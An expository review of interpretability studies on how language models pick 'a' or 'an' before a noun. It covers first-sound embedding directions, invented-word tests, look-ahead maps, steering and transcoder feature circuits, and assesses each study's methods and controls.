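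For a property with only two values, though, removing a single direction can be enough to produce the linear result. If **d** runs from the average consonant-initial embedding to the average vowel-initial one, removing it makes the two averages coincide. No linear classifier can then do better than chance, even if a more flexible one could. This may also be why the accuracies fell below chance. If the averages match over the whole list, any difference left in the training words must be balanced by an opposite difference in the held-out words, so the classifier learns a pattern that is reversed there.

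A second check, with a small neural network, is more informative because the network can also use nonlinear patterns. With the full embeddings, the network's accuracy on the exceptions was at least 98 percent, weighting the two groups equally. Without **d**, it fell to between 49 and 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Tests of first letters in GPT-J gave quite different results. MW and JB removed the direction for a token's first letter from its embedding and asked the model to name the letter. It was still right about 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 96.7 percent for unchanged embeddings. Errors rose to about 25 percent only when they flipped the embedding's component along that direction to negative. Part of the difference comes from having 26 letters to choose from. If the model picks the letter with the highest score, it can still pick the right letter at a score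 of zero when the other 25 scores are negative. MW and JB also tested the model's own answers, whereas Kim and Lee had so far tested only classifiers.

### Five hundred invented words

To find out whether the model uses **d**, Kim and Lee adapted a test the psychologist Jean Berko devised in 1958. In the original, speakers hear an invented noun such as "wug" and have to form its plural. They can't have memorized "wugs", so a correct answer suggests they are applying a general pattern.

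A language model's equivalent of a new word is a new embedding. For each model, Kim and Lee drew 500 random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings of ordinary words. They removed each vector's component along **d** and added back an amount α of their choosing:

$$\mathbf{z}(\alpha) = \tilde{\mathbf{z}} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}.$$

Here $\tilde{\mathbf{z}}$ is the random vector without its **d** component. α takes 30 values, from somewhat below the average for real words that begin with a consonant to somewhat above the average for those that begin with a vowel. The 30 versions of an invented word differ only in α.

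The invented words were about as far from the center of the vocabulary as real words, but did not closely resemble any existing word. In Llama, an invented word's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbor averaged 0.23, compared with 0.68 for a real word.

Kim and Lee assigned each vector to an unused token, put the token into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ___", and instructed the model to translate the sentence into English. The Chinese expression for "a" doesn't change with the sound of the noun, so the sentence gives no hint about the English article. They started the English translation with "I saw", so the model had to predict the article at "saw". They measured P(an) − P(a) at that position, which would be −1 if the model were certain of "a" and +1 if it were certain of "an".

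In all three models, the average difference was strongly negative when α matched real consonant-initial words and became positive as α approached the value for vowel-initial words. The most probable next token also changed, from "a" for almost all invented words at the consonant end to "an" for most of them at the vowel end. Only the invented words' component along **d** had changed, so it must have caused the switch.

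The preference for "a" at one end was stronger than the preference for "an" at the other. Kim and Lee attribute this to the greater frequency of "a" in English, which would bias the model towards it before it has any information about the noun. Such a bias can produce the asymmetry even if the embedding has an equally strong effect in both directions. As a made-up example, suppose that only the two articles are possible and the model starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of "a". If the embedding shifts the odds by a factor of 20 in either direction, a consonant-like word leads to odds of 80 to 1 for "a", and a vowel-like word to only 5 to 1 for "an". The probability of "an" minus the probability of "a" is then −0.98 in the first case and +0.67 in the second.

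### Using a sound and reporting it

Kim and Lee then used the same 500 invented words and the same values of α, but asked the models about the sound directly. The prompt mentioned the phrase "the ___" and asked whether the noun begins with a vowel sound in English, yes or no. A second version asked about a consonant sound. If the models drew on **d** to answer, a higher α should have made "yes" steadily more likely in the first version and less likely in the second. The effects were much weaker than for the articles, and the answers did not shift steadily in the expected direction.

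They call this a dissociation between using information about sound and reporting it. They argue that people rely on the same knowledge of how a word sounds for both abilities. A model could learn the two from different parts of its training text. It can learn which article to use from the many places where "a" or "an" precedes a word, but it learns to answer questions about pronunciation from passages that describe pronunciation, which are much rarer.

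Other work also finds a gap between what models do with language and how they answer questions about it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. It compared the probabilities each model assigned to the sentences with the model's answers to questions about them. Both methods were fairly accurate, but on the harder pairs they agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

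A model can also fail to answer correctly because of how it is asked. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, warn that poor answers to questions about language don't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. For example, when MW and JB asked GPT-J whether a word contains a given letter, it tended to answer yes to everything, even though it could often spell the word. Kim and Lee don't report how their models answered the same questions about real words such as "apple". If those answers were also poor, we could conclude little about **d** from the weak effect. Kim and Lee's three models are also small, with one to three billion parameters. Song and colleagues found that models with at least 70 billion parameters did better when tested with questions than when tested by their probabilities, while smaller ones did the reverse.

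The gap doesn't extend to every explicit task about sound. McLaughlin and colleagues asked Llama for words that rhyme with "leet", after subtracting the direction for its vowel from the word's embedding and adding the direction for the vowel in "bet". As they strengthened the change, the model's suggestions moved towards words with the new vowel. In *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models*, Ji, Hu and Hu (2026) asked a Qwen model for a character with the same initial consonant as a given one, and could shift the answer to a different consonant by changing the given character's embedding.

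Tone was much harder for them to change, although a classifier could read it easily from the embeddings. The Qwen2.5 base models they tested also scored close to chance, at 51 to 56 percent, when telling apart characters that differed only in tone. So models can use some information about sound in an explicit task while failing to use other information that a classifier reads just as easily. Kim and Lee's result would make sense if **d** mainly encodes which article a word takes and the models use something else to answer questions about pronunciation. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, found that information about rhymes and syllables is usually clearest in the middle layers, so an answer about sound may depend on more than the embedding.

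### A general rule or memorized pairs?

The models evidently respond to a property that many words share, rather than relying only on thousands of stored pairs such as "apple" with "an" and "banana" with "a". No stored pair exists for the invented words, so a model that relied only on such pairs might write "a" every time or choose erratically, but nothing would make it switch to "an" as α increased.

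A model might also work by analogy, treating a new word like the known words it most resembles. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) tests rules against analogy by giving GPT-J invented adjectives to turn into nouns and comparing its choices with those of a rule-based model and an analogical model. In the article test, resemblance to particular words is an unlikely explanation, because the invented words had no close neighbors and only their component along **d** changed. But resemblance to the whole class of vowel-initial words, measured along **d**, would be hard to distinguish from a rule. Kim and Lee call the models' behavior "rule-like" but don't claim that the models apply a symbolic rule.

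The test also covers less than Berko's did. A child who hears "wug" has to work out from its sound which plural it takes. Kim and Lee set the relevant property themselves by choosing α, so they tested whether the models use it in a general way, not how a new word would acquire it. For real words, a model may have learned this property one word at a time, and it would probably have to for "hour" and "honor", where the spelling suggests the wrong article. The model can therefore use both memory and a general rule, storing a value for each word and applying the same procedure to all of them.

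The invented noun was also already in the prompt. By the time the model reached "saw", attention could retrieve the noun's embedding from the Chinese sentence, much as GPT-2 Large could retrieve "apple" from "apple tree". The test shows that models use information about a word's first sound, or at least about the article it takes, when the word is already in the prompt. In most text the noun has not appeared yet, so the model would first have to predict it at the article position. Kim and Lee looked for such a prediction in a separate experiment.

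## Can the coming word be read and changed before the article is written?

Kim and Lee looked for a prediction of the coming word at the article position. They used Future Lens, a method meant to decode the token after next from a single internal state.

### A map from one state to the next

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) developed the method on GPT-J-6B in *Future Lens*. In their example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York". The final state at "in" produces "New", and the final state at "New" produces "York". To test whether the state at "in" already contains enough information to predict "York", they trained a linear map that takes the state at "in" from some layer and estimates the final state at "New". Applying the model's own unembedding to this estimate gives a ranking of tokens, in which "York" should come first.

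This linear map was only a little better than a baseline that relied on how often tokens follow one another. The baseline was right 20.1 percent of the time. With states from layer 14, the map was right roughly 17 to 29 percent of the time, depending on the kind of token it started from.

Copying the state into an unrelated prompt and checking whether the model continued as in the original text gave better results. With a prompt optimized for this purpose, it did so about 48 percent of the time. In this test the model reads "New" before it has to produce "York", which helps with common pairs, but the result is still far above the baseline. The middle layers worked best, whereas the immediate next token was easiest to read from the last layer.

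Kim and Lee chose the linear version, which has the advantage that they can also run it backwards.

### Reading the coming word

Each of Kim and Lee's examples consists of two consecutive sentences from English Wikipedia, the second of which contains "a" or "an". One includes the words "appears in Multiversity as a member of the Justice League". The article position is "as", and the coming word is "member". If *t* is the article position and *L* the last layer, the map for layer ℓ is

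$$F_\ell(h_t^{(\ell)}) = W_\ell\, h_t^{(\ell)} + \mathbf{b}_\ell \;\approx\; h_{t+1}^{(L)}.$$

They trained the map to reproduce the model's predictions after the article, rather than the exact state. If *P* is the distribution the model computes after reading the article, and *Q* is the distribution decoded from the map's estimate, training minimizes the average of

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

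This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when *Q* gives little probability to tokens that *P* favors.

For each of the three small models, Kim and Lee collected 100,000 examples, half with "a" and half with "an", and kept 10,000 for testing. They counted how often the word that followed the article was among the five most probable tokens decoded from the map. In late layers, this share reached about 90 percent in all three models.

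A control experiment used a randomly chosen word in place of the article. In a sentence about "subatomic particles", for example, the map gets the state just before "atomic" and has to predict "particles". The map was much less accurate in these cases, so the result for articles doesn't reflect a general ability to read any word two tokens ahead.

"A" gives almost no information about the next word except its first sound, so most of the evidence for "member" is already available at "as". "Atomic" gives much more information about what follows it, which may explain some of this difference. Even if the earlier state contains "atomic" as the expected next token, a linear map may be unable to recover what usually comes after it. The control therefore shows that the coming word is unusually easy to read before an article, but the model need not have a special mechanism for articles.

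Another useful baseline, which Kim and Lee don't report, would be to guess the five most common words after each article, since "a member" and "an example" are frequent phrases. It would probably score well below 90 percent, but it would show how much of the agreement requires information about the particular sentence.

### Does a readable word mean that the model planned it?

A word can be readable in advance even if the model hasn't stored it for later use. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained similar look-ahead maps on Gemma 2 2B to find out whether the maps rely on pre-caching. Wu and colleagues use this term for information that the model computes at one token for use at later ones.

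For each feature, Rofin and colleagues measured how much removing it changed the model's predictions of later tokens, relative to its prediction of the next token. Features with a high ratio mainly serve later tokens. In every map they tried, up to five tokens ahead, this ratio correlated negatively with how much the map used a feature. If look-ahead depended on pre-caching, the maps should have used high-ratio features most. The researchers conclude that look-ahead arises because predicting neighboring tokens requires similar features, not because the model plans.

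This conclusion does not rule out planning in the choice of article. In the Newton prompt, an "apple" feature at "was" would help to predict the next token, "an", so it could count as serving the next token under Rofin and colleagues' ratio. It could still be part of a short plan if the model uses "apple" to choose "an".

### Which articles did the data include?

Kim and Lee kept an example only if the model's top prediction was correct for both the article and the word after it. The 90 percent figure therefore describes only words that the model predicts correctly once it has read the article. A model that can predict "member" after "as a" can often make a good guess at it after "as", because the article adds so little information. The figure for all articles would almost certainly be lower.

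Pal and colleagues used a weaker filter, which required the model to be right only about the next token. Such selection can strongly affect the results. Their best method found the token after that in 26 percent of cases when GPT-J gave its next-token prediction less than 30 percent probability, and in 95 percent when the probability was at least 90 percent.

Kim and Lee don't report what share of articles their filter removed, but it was probably large. In Miller and Neo's text sample, GPT-2 Large ranked "an" first about an eighth as often as "an" occurred. Even if "an" had followed every time the model ranked it first, the first condition alone would have removed about seven of every eight occurrences. More recent models should do better, but the next token is often hard to predict before an article because "the", a plural noun or a preposition would also fit.

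The filter is reasonable because studying how a model uses its forecast requires cases in which it has one, and the second condition lets researchers check that forecast against the text. But the filter favors sentences in which one word is much more likely than the rest. It removes many of the sentences where "apple", "branch" and "coconut" are all plausible, and the model may choose the article differently in those. The top-five measure is also lenient, since it counts a success even when the model ranks four other words above the right one.

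### Changing the first sound of the forecast

Next, Kim and Lee tested whether changing the forecast changes the article. For the rhyming couplets, a probe could read the rhyme at the line break in several models that didn't use it. Ma and Rui suggest that attention may have brought information about the rhyme to that position without any later computation using it. The same could be true of "member" at the word "as".

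Kim and Lee started from **d**, the first-sound direction in the embeddings. The three small models use the same vectors for prediction, so adding **d** to the final state at the article raises the logits of vowel-initial words as a group. To influence the article itself, they needed a corresponding direction one token earlier.

They could calculate it because they had required the matrix *W* to be orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, and its transpose reverses the operation. They therefore carried **d** back through the transpose:

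$$\mathbf{s}_\ell = W_\ell^{\top}\mathbf{d}.$$

Moving the state at the article position by an amount δ along **s** then changes the forecast by the same amount along **d**, and in no other direction:

$$W_\ell\,(h + \delta\,\mathbf{s}_\ell) + \mathbf{b}_\ell \;=\; (W_\ell\, h + \mathbf{b}_\ell) + \delta\,\mathbf{d}.$$

This leaves out the rescaling before the unembedding, as Kim and Lee do. In the late layers, maps restricted to orthogonal matrices reached the same peak agreement as unrestricted maps.

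They then calculated the average component along **s** in the training examples, separately for "a" and "an". For the test they took 1,000 examples in which the model's top prediction was "a" and 1,000 in which it was "an". In each one, they replaced the state's component along **s** with the average for the opposite article:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\mathbf{s}_\ell)\,\mathbf{s}_\ell + \mu\,\mathbf{s}_\ell.$$

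If the component averaged −3 for "a" examples and +3 for "an" examples, Kim and Lee would change an "a" example's component from, say, −2 to +3 and leave the rest of its state the same. They then ran the remaining layers as usual and checked whether the top prediction had changed to the other article.

Steering along a single direction in the most effective layer reversed the choice between "a" and "an" in roughly 84 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the model. Steering from "a" towards "an" raised the probability of "an" and lowered that of "a", and steering the other way did the reverse. Steering reversed most choices only in late layers.

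### The same experiment at 70 billion parameters

Kim and Lee repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers and more than twenty times as many parameters as the largest of the other three models. This model uses separate vectors for reading and predicting tokens, so they found **d** in the prediction vectors. To save computation, they tested only every second layer from layer 40 upwards.

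The five most probable tokens included the coming word in 81.8 percent of article cases, compared with 45.1 percent for random words. Both figures come from the last layer, where agreement for articles was highest. The larger model's lower figure for articles doesn't necessarily mean that it anticipates less. Each model's filter keeps the words that model predicts correctly, and a stronger model can correctly predict harder words.

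Steering at layer 78 changed the article in 86.1 percent of cases on average. It changed "an" to "a" 92.5 percent of the time and "a" to "an" 79.7 percent of the time. A general preference for the more common "a" would produce a difference in this direction.

### Is this the sound of the noun or the choice of article?

Kim and Lee conclude that the model forecasts the coming word and uses its first sound to choose the article. The evidence that the model forecasts the word is strong for the predictable words in their data. It is less clear that **s** represents the forecast word's sound, because **s** could instead represent the model's choice of article.

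This ambiguity comes from how they trained the map, whose target is the model's prediction *after* reading the article. Once a model has read "an", it has to favor vowel-initial words, whatever led it to write "an". In the filtered data, the article in the text is also always the one the model was about to choose. A map could therefore learn that a state that favors "an" is followed by one that favors vowel-initial words. Carrying **d** back through such a map would give a direction for "an" against "a", and steering along it would change the article without first changing anything about the noun.

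The arithmetic of the last layer makes this concern more specific. If **e** stands for a token's output vector and γ for the fixed scaling that the model applies before the unembedding, the logit difference between the articles is

$$z_{\text{an}} - z_{\text{a}} = \frac{\mathbf{g}\cdot h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \mathbf{g} = \gamma \odot (\mathbf{e}_{\text{an}} - \mathbf{e}_{\text{a}}).$$

Here ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and RMS(*h*) is a positive number that measures the size of the state. Moving the final state by δ along **s** adds δ(**g** · **s**) to the numerator. If **s** were at right angles to **g**, this couldn't change which article has the higher logit, so if steering the final state flipped the article, **s** would have to point partly along the article direction **g**. The argument isn't exact at layer 78 of 80, because two more layers still process the change,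 but two layers can do little to compute the article from the noun's sound.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) analyze interventions of this kind in *Whose Effect Is It?* They find that when a task has only two possible answers, nearly all examples share a single direction in the final state that determines the answer. They also prove that, under this condition, intervening along either the shared direction or the average difference between the states for the two answers has, to a first approximation, the same average effect as copying the entire final state from the other run. Near the output, a direction that only separates "an" cases from "a" cases could therefore produce a high flip rate.

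Tanyel and Ayvaz mainly warn that methods that search for the direction with the largest effect can find one that changes the output more than copying the whole state does. They attribute most of this excess to the search. The warning applies less to Kim and Lee, who never trained **s** to flip articles. They trained the map to predict what comes after the article, and they found **d** from the words that follow articles, not from "a" and "an" themselves.

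A related risk is that steering can make a model use information in a way it normally doesn't. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) found a direction in an MLP layer that changed the output by activating a dormant pathway, one that had little influence in unmodified runs. Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate the problem with two coordinates, where the input changes only the first and the output depends only on the second. Copying the whole state from another run therefore has no effect, but copying only the component along the diagonal between them changes both coordinates, and therefore the output. A different problem is more likely for the article, because the pathway from the state to the logits of "a" and "an" is certainly active in normal runs.

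### Why does steering work only in the last layers?

In the 70-billion-parameter model, as in the smaller ones, the forecast can be read in earlier layers than those where steering works. This order partly fits Kim and Lee's account, because the model would have to anticipate the noun before it could use the noun's sound. But their account also suggests that steering should work once the forecast is available and before the model has chosen the article. If changing the forecast's first sound at that stage does nothing, the model may not be using **s** there.

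This pattern is expected if **s** mainly represents the choice of article. A model's final layers are the most directly involved in predicting the next token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* estimates which words a state at each layer tends to make the model write, now or later, based on the state's average effect across many texts. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts to five after being asked to introspect while counting. Words such as "thoughts" rank highly at intermediate layers, but the predicted next token replaces them in the last few. At the article position, that token is "a" or "an". The last layers can still carry information about the noun, though, since the forecast in the 70-billion-parameter model was most accurate at the last layer.

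The late effect could have other explanations. The earlier layers may represent the noun as "apple" without a separate component for its first sound, and the model may convert this to a preference for "an" only near the end. In that case, steering along **s** in the earlier layers would have little effect, although replacing "apple" with "coconut" there would change the article. Alternatively, attention in later layers may bring back the original information and undo the change made by steering.

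Copying the whole state would help to separate these possibilities. If copying the whole state from an "an" example flipped the article at a layer where steering along **s** failed, that layer would contain information that matters for the article, but mostly in other directions. If copying also failed, the model would probably be relying on information that arrives later. Another check would be to remove the part of **s** along **g** and steer with what remains. Kim and Lee report neither test, and their random-word control tests only how well the map can read the coming word, not what steering changes.

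They acknowledge that their explanation depends on an auxiliary map and that the analysis "does not identify the exact computations by which the model implements this mechanism". They call for a more detailed account of the circuit.

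## Do features for the coming noun cause the choice of article?

Kim and Lee steered along a direction that may itself have represented the choice of article. Hanna and Ameisen instead changed features for the coming noun, such as "accountant", in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where a model had correctly favored it, but made almost no difference where the right article was "a".

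### Transcoders

Tracing how one concept affects another through an MLP is difficult. Dunefsky and Chlenski, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an interpretable feature is typically a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to get from the MLP's input to its output through a layer of separate features. In Hanna and Ameisen's notation, it computes

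$$\mathbf{z} = f(\mathbf{W}_{enc}\,\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}' = \mathbf{W}_{dec}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}.$$

Here **h** is the vector that the MLP receives at one token, and $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}'$ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. The entries of **z** are the feature activations. Each row of $\mathbf{W}_{enc}$ determines which inputs activate one feature, and the matching column of $\mathbf{W}_{dec}$ is the vector that this feature adds to the output. In the Qwen-3 transcoders, *f* turns negative values into zero, so a feature is either off or positively active. Training adjusts only the transcoder. It rewards accurate estimates and penalizes large activations, so most features are zero on any given token.

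To intervene on a feature, Hanna and Ameisen change its entry in **z**, which gives a new vector **z**′, and add the resulting difference to the real MLP's output:

$$\Delta = \mathbf{W}_{dec}(\mathbf{z}' - \mathbf{z}).$$

Suppose an "accountant" feature has an activation of 8. Setting the activation to zero subtracts 8 times the feature's output vector from the MLP's output, while multiplying the activation by five adds 32 times that vector. The boost is four times as large as the ablation and in the opposite direction. In both cases, the rest of the MLP's output stays the same, including anything the transcoder did not reproduce.

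### Feature circuits

A feature circuit is a graph that shows which features affect other features and the output on a single prompt. Hanna and Ameisen compute theirs with a method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They first replace every MLP with its transcoder. The transcoder's estimate is never perfect, so they also add an error term, which is the MLP's real output minus the estimate. On that prompt, the resulting "local replacement model" computes exactly what the original model does.

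They then hold two things fixed at their values from the original run: the attention pattern, which is how much each token draws on each earlier token, and the denominators in the model's rescaling steps. Attention still carries information between tokens, but changing a feature can no longer alter where the model attends.

With these fixed, the transcoder features are the only nonlinear parts left, and everything between them is linear. The direct effect of a source feature *s* on a later feature *t* is then

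$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \; \mathbf{w}_{dec,s}^{\top}\, J \,\mathbf{w}_{enc,t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of *s*, $\mathbf{w}_{dec,s}$ is the vector it writes, and $\mathbf{w}_{enc,t}$ is the vector that determines what activates *t*. The matrix *J* maps a change where *s* writes to the resulting change where *t* reads, through the residual stream and the fixed attention. If the target is an output token, its unembedding vector minus the vocabulary average replaces $\mathbf{w}_{enc,t}$.

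A feature can also affect the output through a chain of other features. To measure this total influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of all the effects and scale those entering each node so that they add up to 1. They then multiply the values along every path and add up the paths:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Suppose features for "accountant" supply 20 percent of the input to features that promote "an", and those features supply 30 percent of the input to the logit of "an". This path then accounts for 6 percent of the influence on that logit.

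### The prompts

Hanna and Ameisen used prompts that describe something and stop just before the article. The language model Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the descriptions, and the researchers filtered them by hand and rewrote some that were too vague. Of the 108 professions described, 86 take "a" and 22 take "an". Another 350 prompts describe concrete nouns, 267 with "a" and 83 with "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right about 77 percent of the time, so the researchers score the two articles separately.

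Each prompt begins with one complete example drawn at random from the same data. For instance, "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist" comes before "Someone who handles financial records is". Without an example, the models didn't pick up the format and wrote something other than an article. The article in the example is "a" about three times in four, so copying it would get only about a quarter of the "an" cases right. The 14-billion-parameter model gets more than 80 percent of them right.

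The model could copy the noun from Miller and Neo's apple tree prompt, but here it has to infer "accountant" from "handles financial records".

### The accountant circuit

In the 14-billion-parameter model's circuit for this prompt, features for accounting are active at "is", where the model predicts the article. They activate features that promote "accountant" or its beginning, "acc". Those features activate others that promote the articles, and these raise the logit of "an", which the model then writes.

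Hanna and Ameisen found planned-word features of this kind even in models that do badly on the task. The features appear simply to represent the word, whether or not the model is planning to write it, and would also fire in a text that already mentions accountants.

This makes it harder to tell whether an individual feature represents the coming word. A feature that fires on texts about accounting could just reflect the sentence's topic, since "financial records" would suggest accounting even if the model expected no particular noun. Such a feature might fit "a bookkeeper" just as well as "an accountant". The features that promote "acc" are better evidence because they favor the beginning of a particular word.

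Hanna and Ameisen's account connects the noun to the article without a separate feature for the noun's first sound. A feature that promotes "acc" might write something close to that token's vector. If so, it might also write the first-sound component that Kim and Lee found in such vectors, and the features that promote "an" could respond to that component. Neither study tested this possibility.

### Setting the features to zero and multiplying them by five

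For the causal tests, Hanna and Ameisen selected planned-word features with an automatic rule. A feature qualified if it was active at the article position and either promoted the coming word or its beginning, or had that word in five of the ten texts that activate the feature most. The rule selected much the same features as they had found by hand.

They then set a model's planned-word features to zero where it had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had not. In each case they measured the change in the probability of the correct article.

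| Intervention | Examples used | Effect when "an" is correct | Effect when "a" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned-word features set to zero | Model was right | Lower probability of "an" | Almost none |
| Planned-word features multiplied by five | Model was wrong | Much higher probability of "an" | Almost none |
| Same number of random features set to zero | Model was right | Occasional harm, with no large effect overall | Occasional harm, with no large effect overall |
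| Same number of random features multiplied by five | Model was wrong | No improvement | No improvement |

The boost helped larger models slightly more. It also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often write "a" where they should write "an". These models seem to have a working connection from the noun to the article, but it is often too weak to overcome their preference for "a". When they failed on "an" examples, they had notably fewer planned-word features active than when they succeeded. Multiplying an activation of zero leaves it at zero, so the boost must have worked through features that were already active.

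The random features are an important control because of how the examples were chosen. When cases are chosen because a model got them right, almost any disturbance is more likely to hurt than help, and the reverse is true of cases it got wrong. For each example, Hanna and Ameisen randomly drew as many features as there were planned-word features from all those active at the article position. Disturbing the random features didn't reproduce the effect, so disturbance alone can't explain it.

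The control matches the number of features but not how active or influential they are. A stricter test would be to boost the features for a different noun, such as "biologist", on the accountant prompt and see whether the model switches from "an" to "a". Hanna and Ameisen ran this kind of swap only in a small experiment on Chinese measure words.

Zeroing the features shows that they contribute to "an" in the model's ordinary operation. Multiplying a feature by five shows only what it can do, because the change may take it well outside its usual range. Ameisen and colleagues note that such experiments often need exaggerated changes, and they suspect this is because the selected features capture only part of the mechanism.

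The selection rule may have a weakness, because its description doesn't give a minimum length for the "beginning" of a word. If "an" counted as the beginning of a noun like "antelope", the rule would select features that promote the article itself, and zeroing them would obviously make "an" less likely. But this could affect only a few nouns, and such features would have a strong direct effect on the article. Hanna and Ameisen did not find such an effect in a later test.

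### Why is there almost no effect when "a" is correct?

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planned-word features matter more for "an" because the model favors "a" by default. That default gives the correct article before "biologist", but something has to override it before "accountant".

Some of the difference could come from measuring probabilities rather than logits. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the logit difference between "an" and "a" is −2 before the noun has any influence, and that planned-word features shift it by 4 toward the correct article. For "accountant" the difference becomes +2, which gives "an" a probability of 88 percent if only the two articles are possible. Removing the features lowers this to 12 percent. For "biologist" the difference becomes −6, and removing the features lowers the probability of "a" only from 99.8 to 88 percent. The features shift the logit difference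 by the same amount in both cases, but removing them changes the model's choice only for "accountant".

This can't explain the result of the boost as easily. Hanna and Ameisen boosted features only where the model had failed, so the probability of "a" had room to rise, but it hardly did. The simplest interpretation is that features for consonant-initial nouns do little to promote "a". However, every model got more than 80 percent of the "a" cases right, so this evidence comes from relatively few failures. Some of those may have occurred because the model expected a different noun, such as "attorney" instead of "lawyer", in which case it may have had few active "lawyer" features to multiply.

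The circuits show a similar asymmetry. On "an" examples, a larger share of the total influence on the output passes through planned-word features when the model is right than when it is wrong. On "a" examples, the difference is smaller and in the opposite direction, although the number of these features is about the same for both articles.

The evidence for backward planning comes from the cases that need "an", which make up 23 percent of the data. A model may represent a noun that takes "a", such as "biologist", just as clearly at the article position, but there is little sign that this representation causes it to write "a".

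### Do the noun features promote "an" directly?

Hanna and Ameisen consider a simpler explanation of their results, which is that the output vector of an "accountant" feature might happen to be similar to the unembedding vector for "an". Some other part of the model could raise the scores of both articles whenever an article is likely to come next, and the "accountant" feature would then make "an" score higher than "a" without activating any further features.

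For this explanation to hold, features for vowel-initial nouns must be more congruent with "an" than with "a" on Miller and Neo's measure, and the difference must be large enough to account for the effect.

To test whether these effects were direct, Hanna and Ameisen repeated both interventions while freezing all the model's other features, so that the planned-word features could still change the logits directly but could no longer activate anything in later layers. The effects were much weaker. Zeroing the planned-word features did less harm, and multiplying them by five reduced the probability of the correct article as often as it increased it. These features therefore don't consistently promote the correct article directly, and most of their effect must go through later features.

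The test does not identify those later features. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the features that promote "a" and "an" play an important role, and these do appear in the right place in the circuits. But freezing everything also blocks any other later feature, including noun features that the selection rule missed. A more specific test, which Hanna and Ameisen don't report, would boost the "accountant" features while freezing only the features that promote articles. If the effect disappeared, it would have to pass through those article features.

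It is also debatable whether a direct effect would have undermined Hanna and Ameisen's claim. If an "accountant" feature raised the logit of "an" directly, it would still cause the model to write "an", as their condition for backward planning requires. But they also describe backward planning as working back from a goal to the words it requires, and a direct effect that came from a chance similarity between two vectors would hardly fit that description. The indirect route fits better, because the model first represents the noun and then activates something specific to the article.

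### Is "an accountant" a single unit?

A second objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word. Models often write a word in several tokens, and nobody would call it planning when a model writes the first token of a word it has already chosen. If "an" is just the first token of "an accountant", the model isn't choosing an earlier word to suit a later one.

Hanna and Ameisen reply with another task, in which a model has to choose "is" rather than "are" when writing "there is 1 dog left". They find features for the planned number in this task too, and they think it is much less plausible that the model stores such a phrase as a unit.

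This argument is reasonable but indirect. A model could choose "is" by planning and still store "an accountant" as a unit, especially since noun phrases with an article are common in ordinary text. The reply also depends on which words would form the unit. A model is unlikely to have stored "is 1 dog left", but "there is 1" is a short and fairly common phrase.

Kim and Lee's results with invented words are more direct evidence that a model can choose the article without relying on a stored phrase, though only for a noun already in the prompt.

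Prompts that call for an adjective before the noun would offer another test. If a prompt made "a skilled accountant" more likely than "an accountant", a model that stores "an accountant" as a unit would still tend to write "an", while a model that anticipates the next word would write "a". In Hanna and Ameisen's prompts, the noun directly follows the article, so both models would choose the same article.

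### The same features in stories

In an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen took planned-word features from the article task and used them to steer models that were continuing text from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The models often wrote the planned word, but much less often wrote it with "a" or "an" in front.

Hanna and Ameisen present this as further evidence that the noun features don't promote the articles directly. It does support that narrow point, because if an "umbrella" feature raised the logit of "an" wherever it was active, steering with it should have produced "an" in stories too.

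The noun features seem to influence the choice between "a" and "an" when the text already calls for an article, as it does after "Someone who handles financial records is". They don't reliably make the model set up a phrase that needs an article, and they often produced the noun without one. This result is less favorable to the broader claim about backward planning.

How much this weakens the claim depends on what the models wrote instead. "The umbrella" and "her umbrella" both fit, but neither counts as a success in this test. It would also help to know how often such nouns follow "a" or "an" in these stories without steering.

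The strength of the steering may also matter. A feature that promotes "umbrella" raises the probability of that word immediately, so a strong enough boost can make the model write it before any article. Hanna and Ameisen saw this in a related experiment, where steering too hard made models write the target word where it didn't fit, or write only that word. The noun is less likely to come out early in the article prompts, because an article is so likely after "is".

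Maar and colleagues report a more favorable result for question answering, where steering towards an answer word also changed the words before it. This may be because a question calls for an answer, and often for an article, in a way that the middle of a story doesn't.

The tests on the article prompts measure only the article, so they can't show that the same features go on to produce the noun, which forward planning also requires. Steering in stories shows that features of this kind can produce the noun, but in a different setting. It would be more convincing to zero the "accountant" features in the original prompt, let the model write two tokens, and find that both "an" and "accountant" had changed.

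### What can the method miss?

The ablation and boosting results are the most reliable, because Hanna and Ameisen made these changes in the model itself, which still contained everything the transcoders fail to capture. The account of the steps in between depends more on the circuits, which miss several parts of the model's computation.

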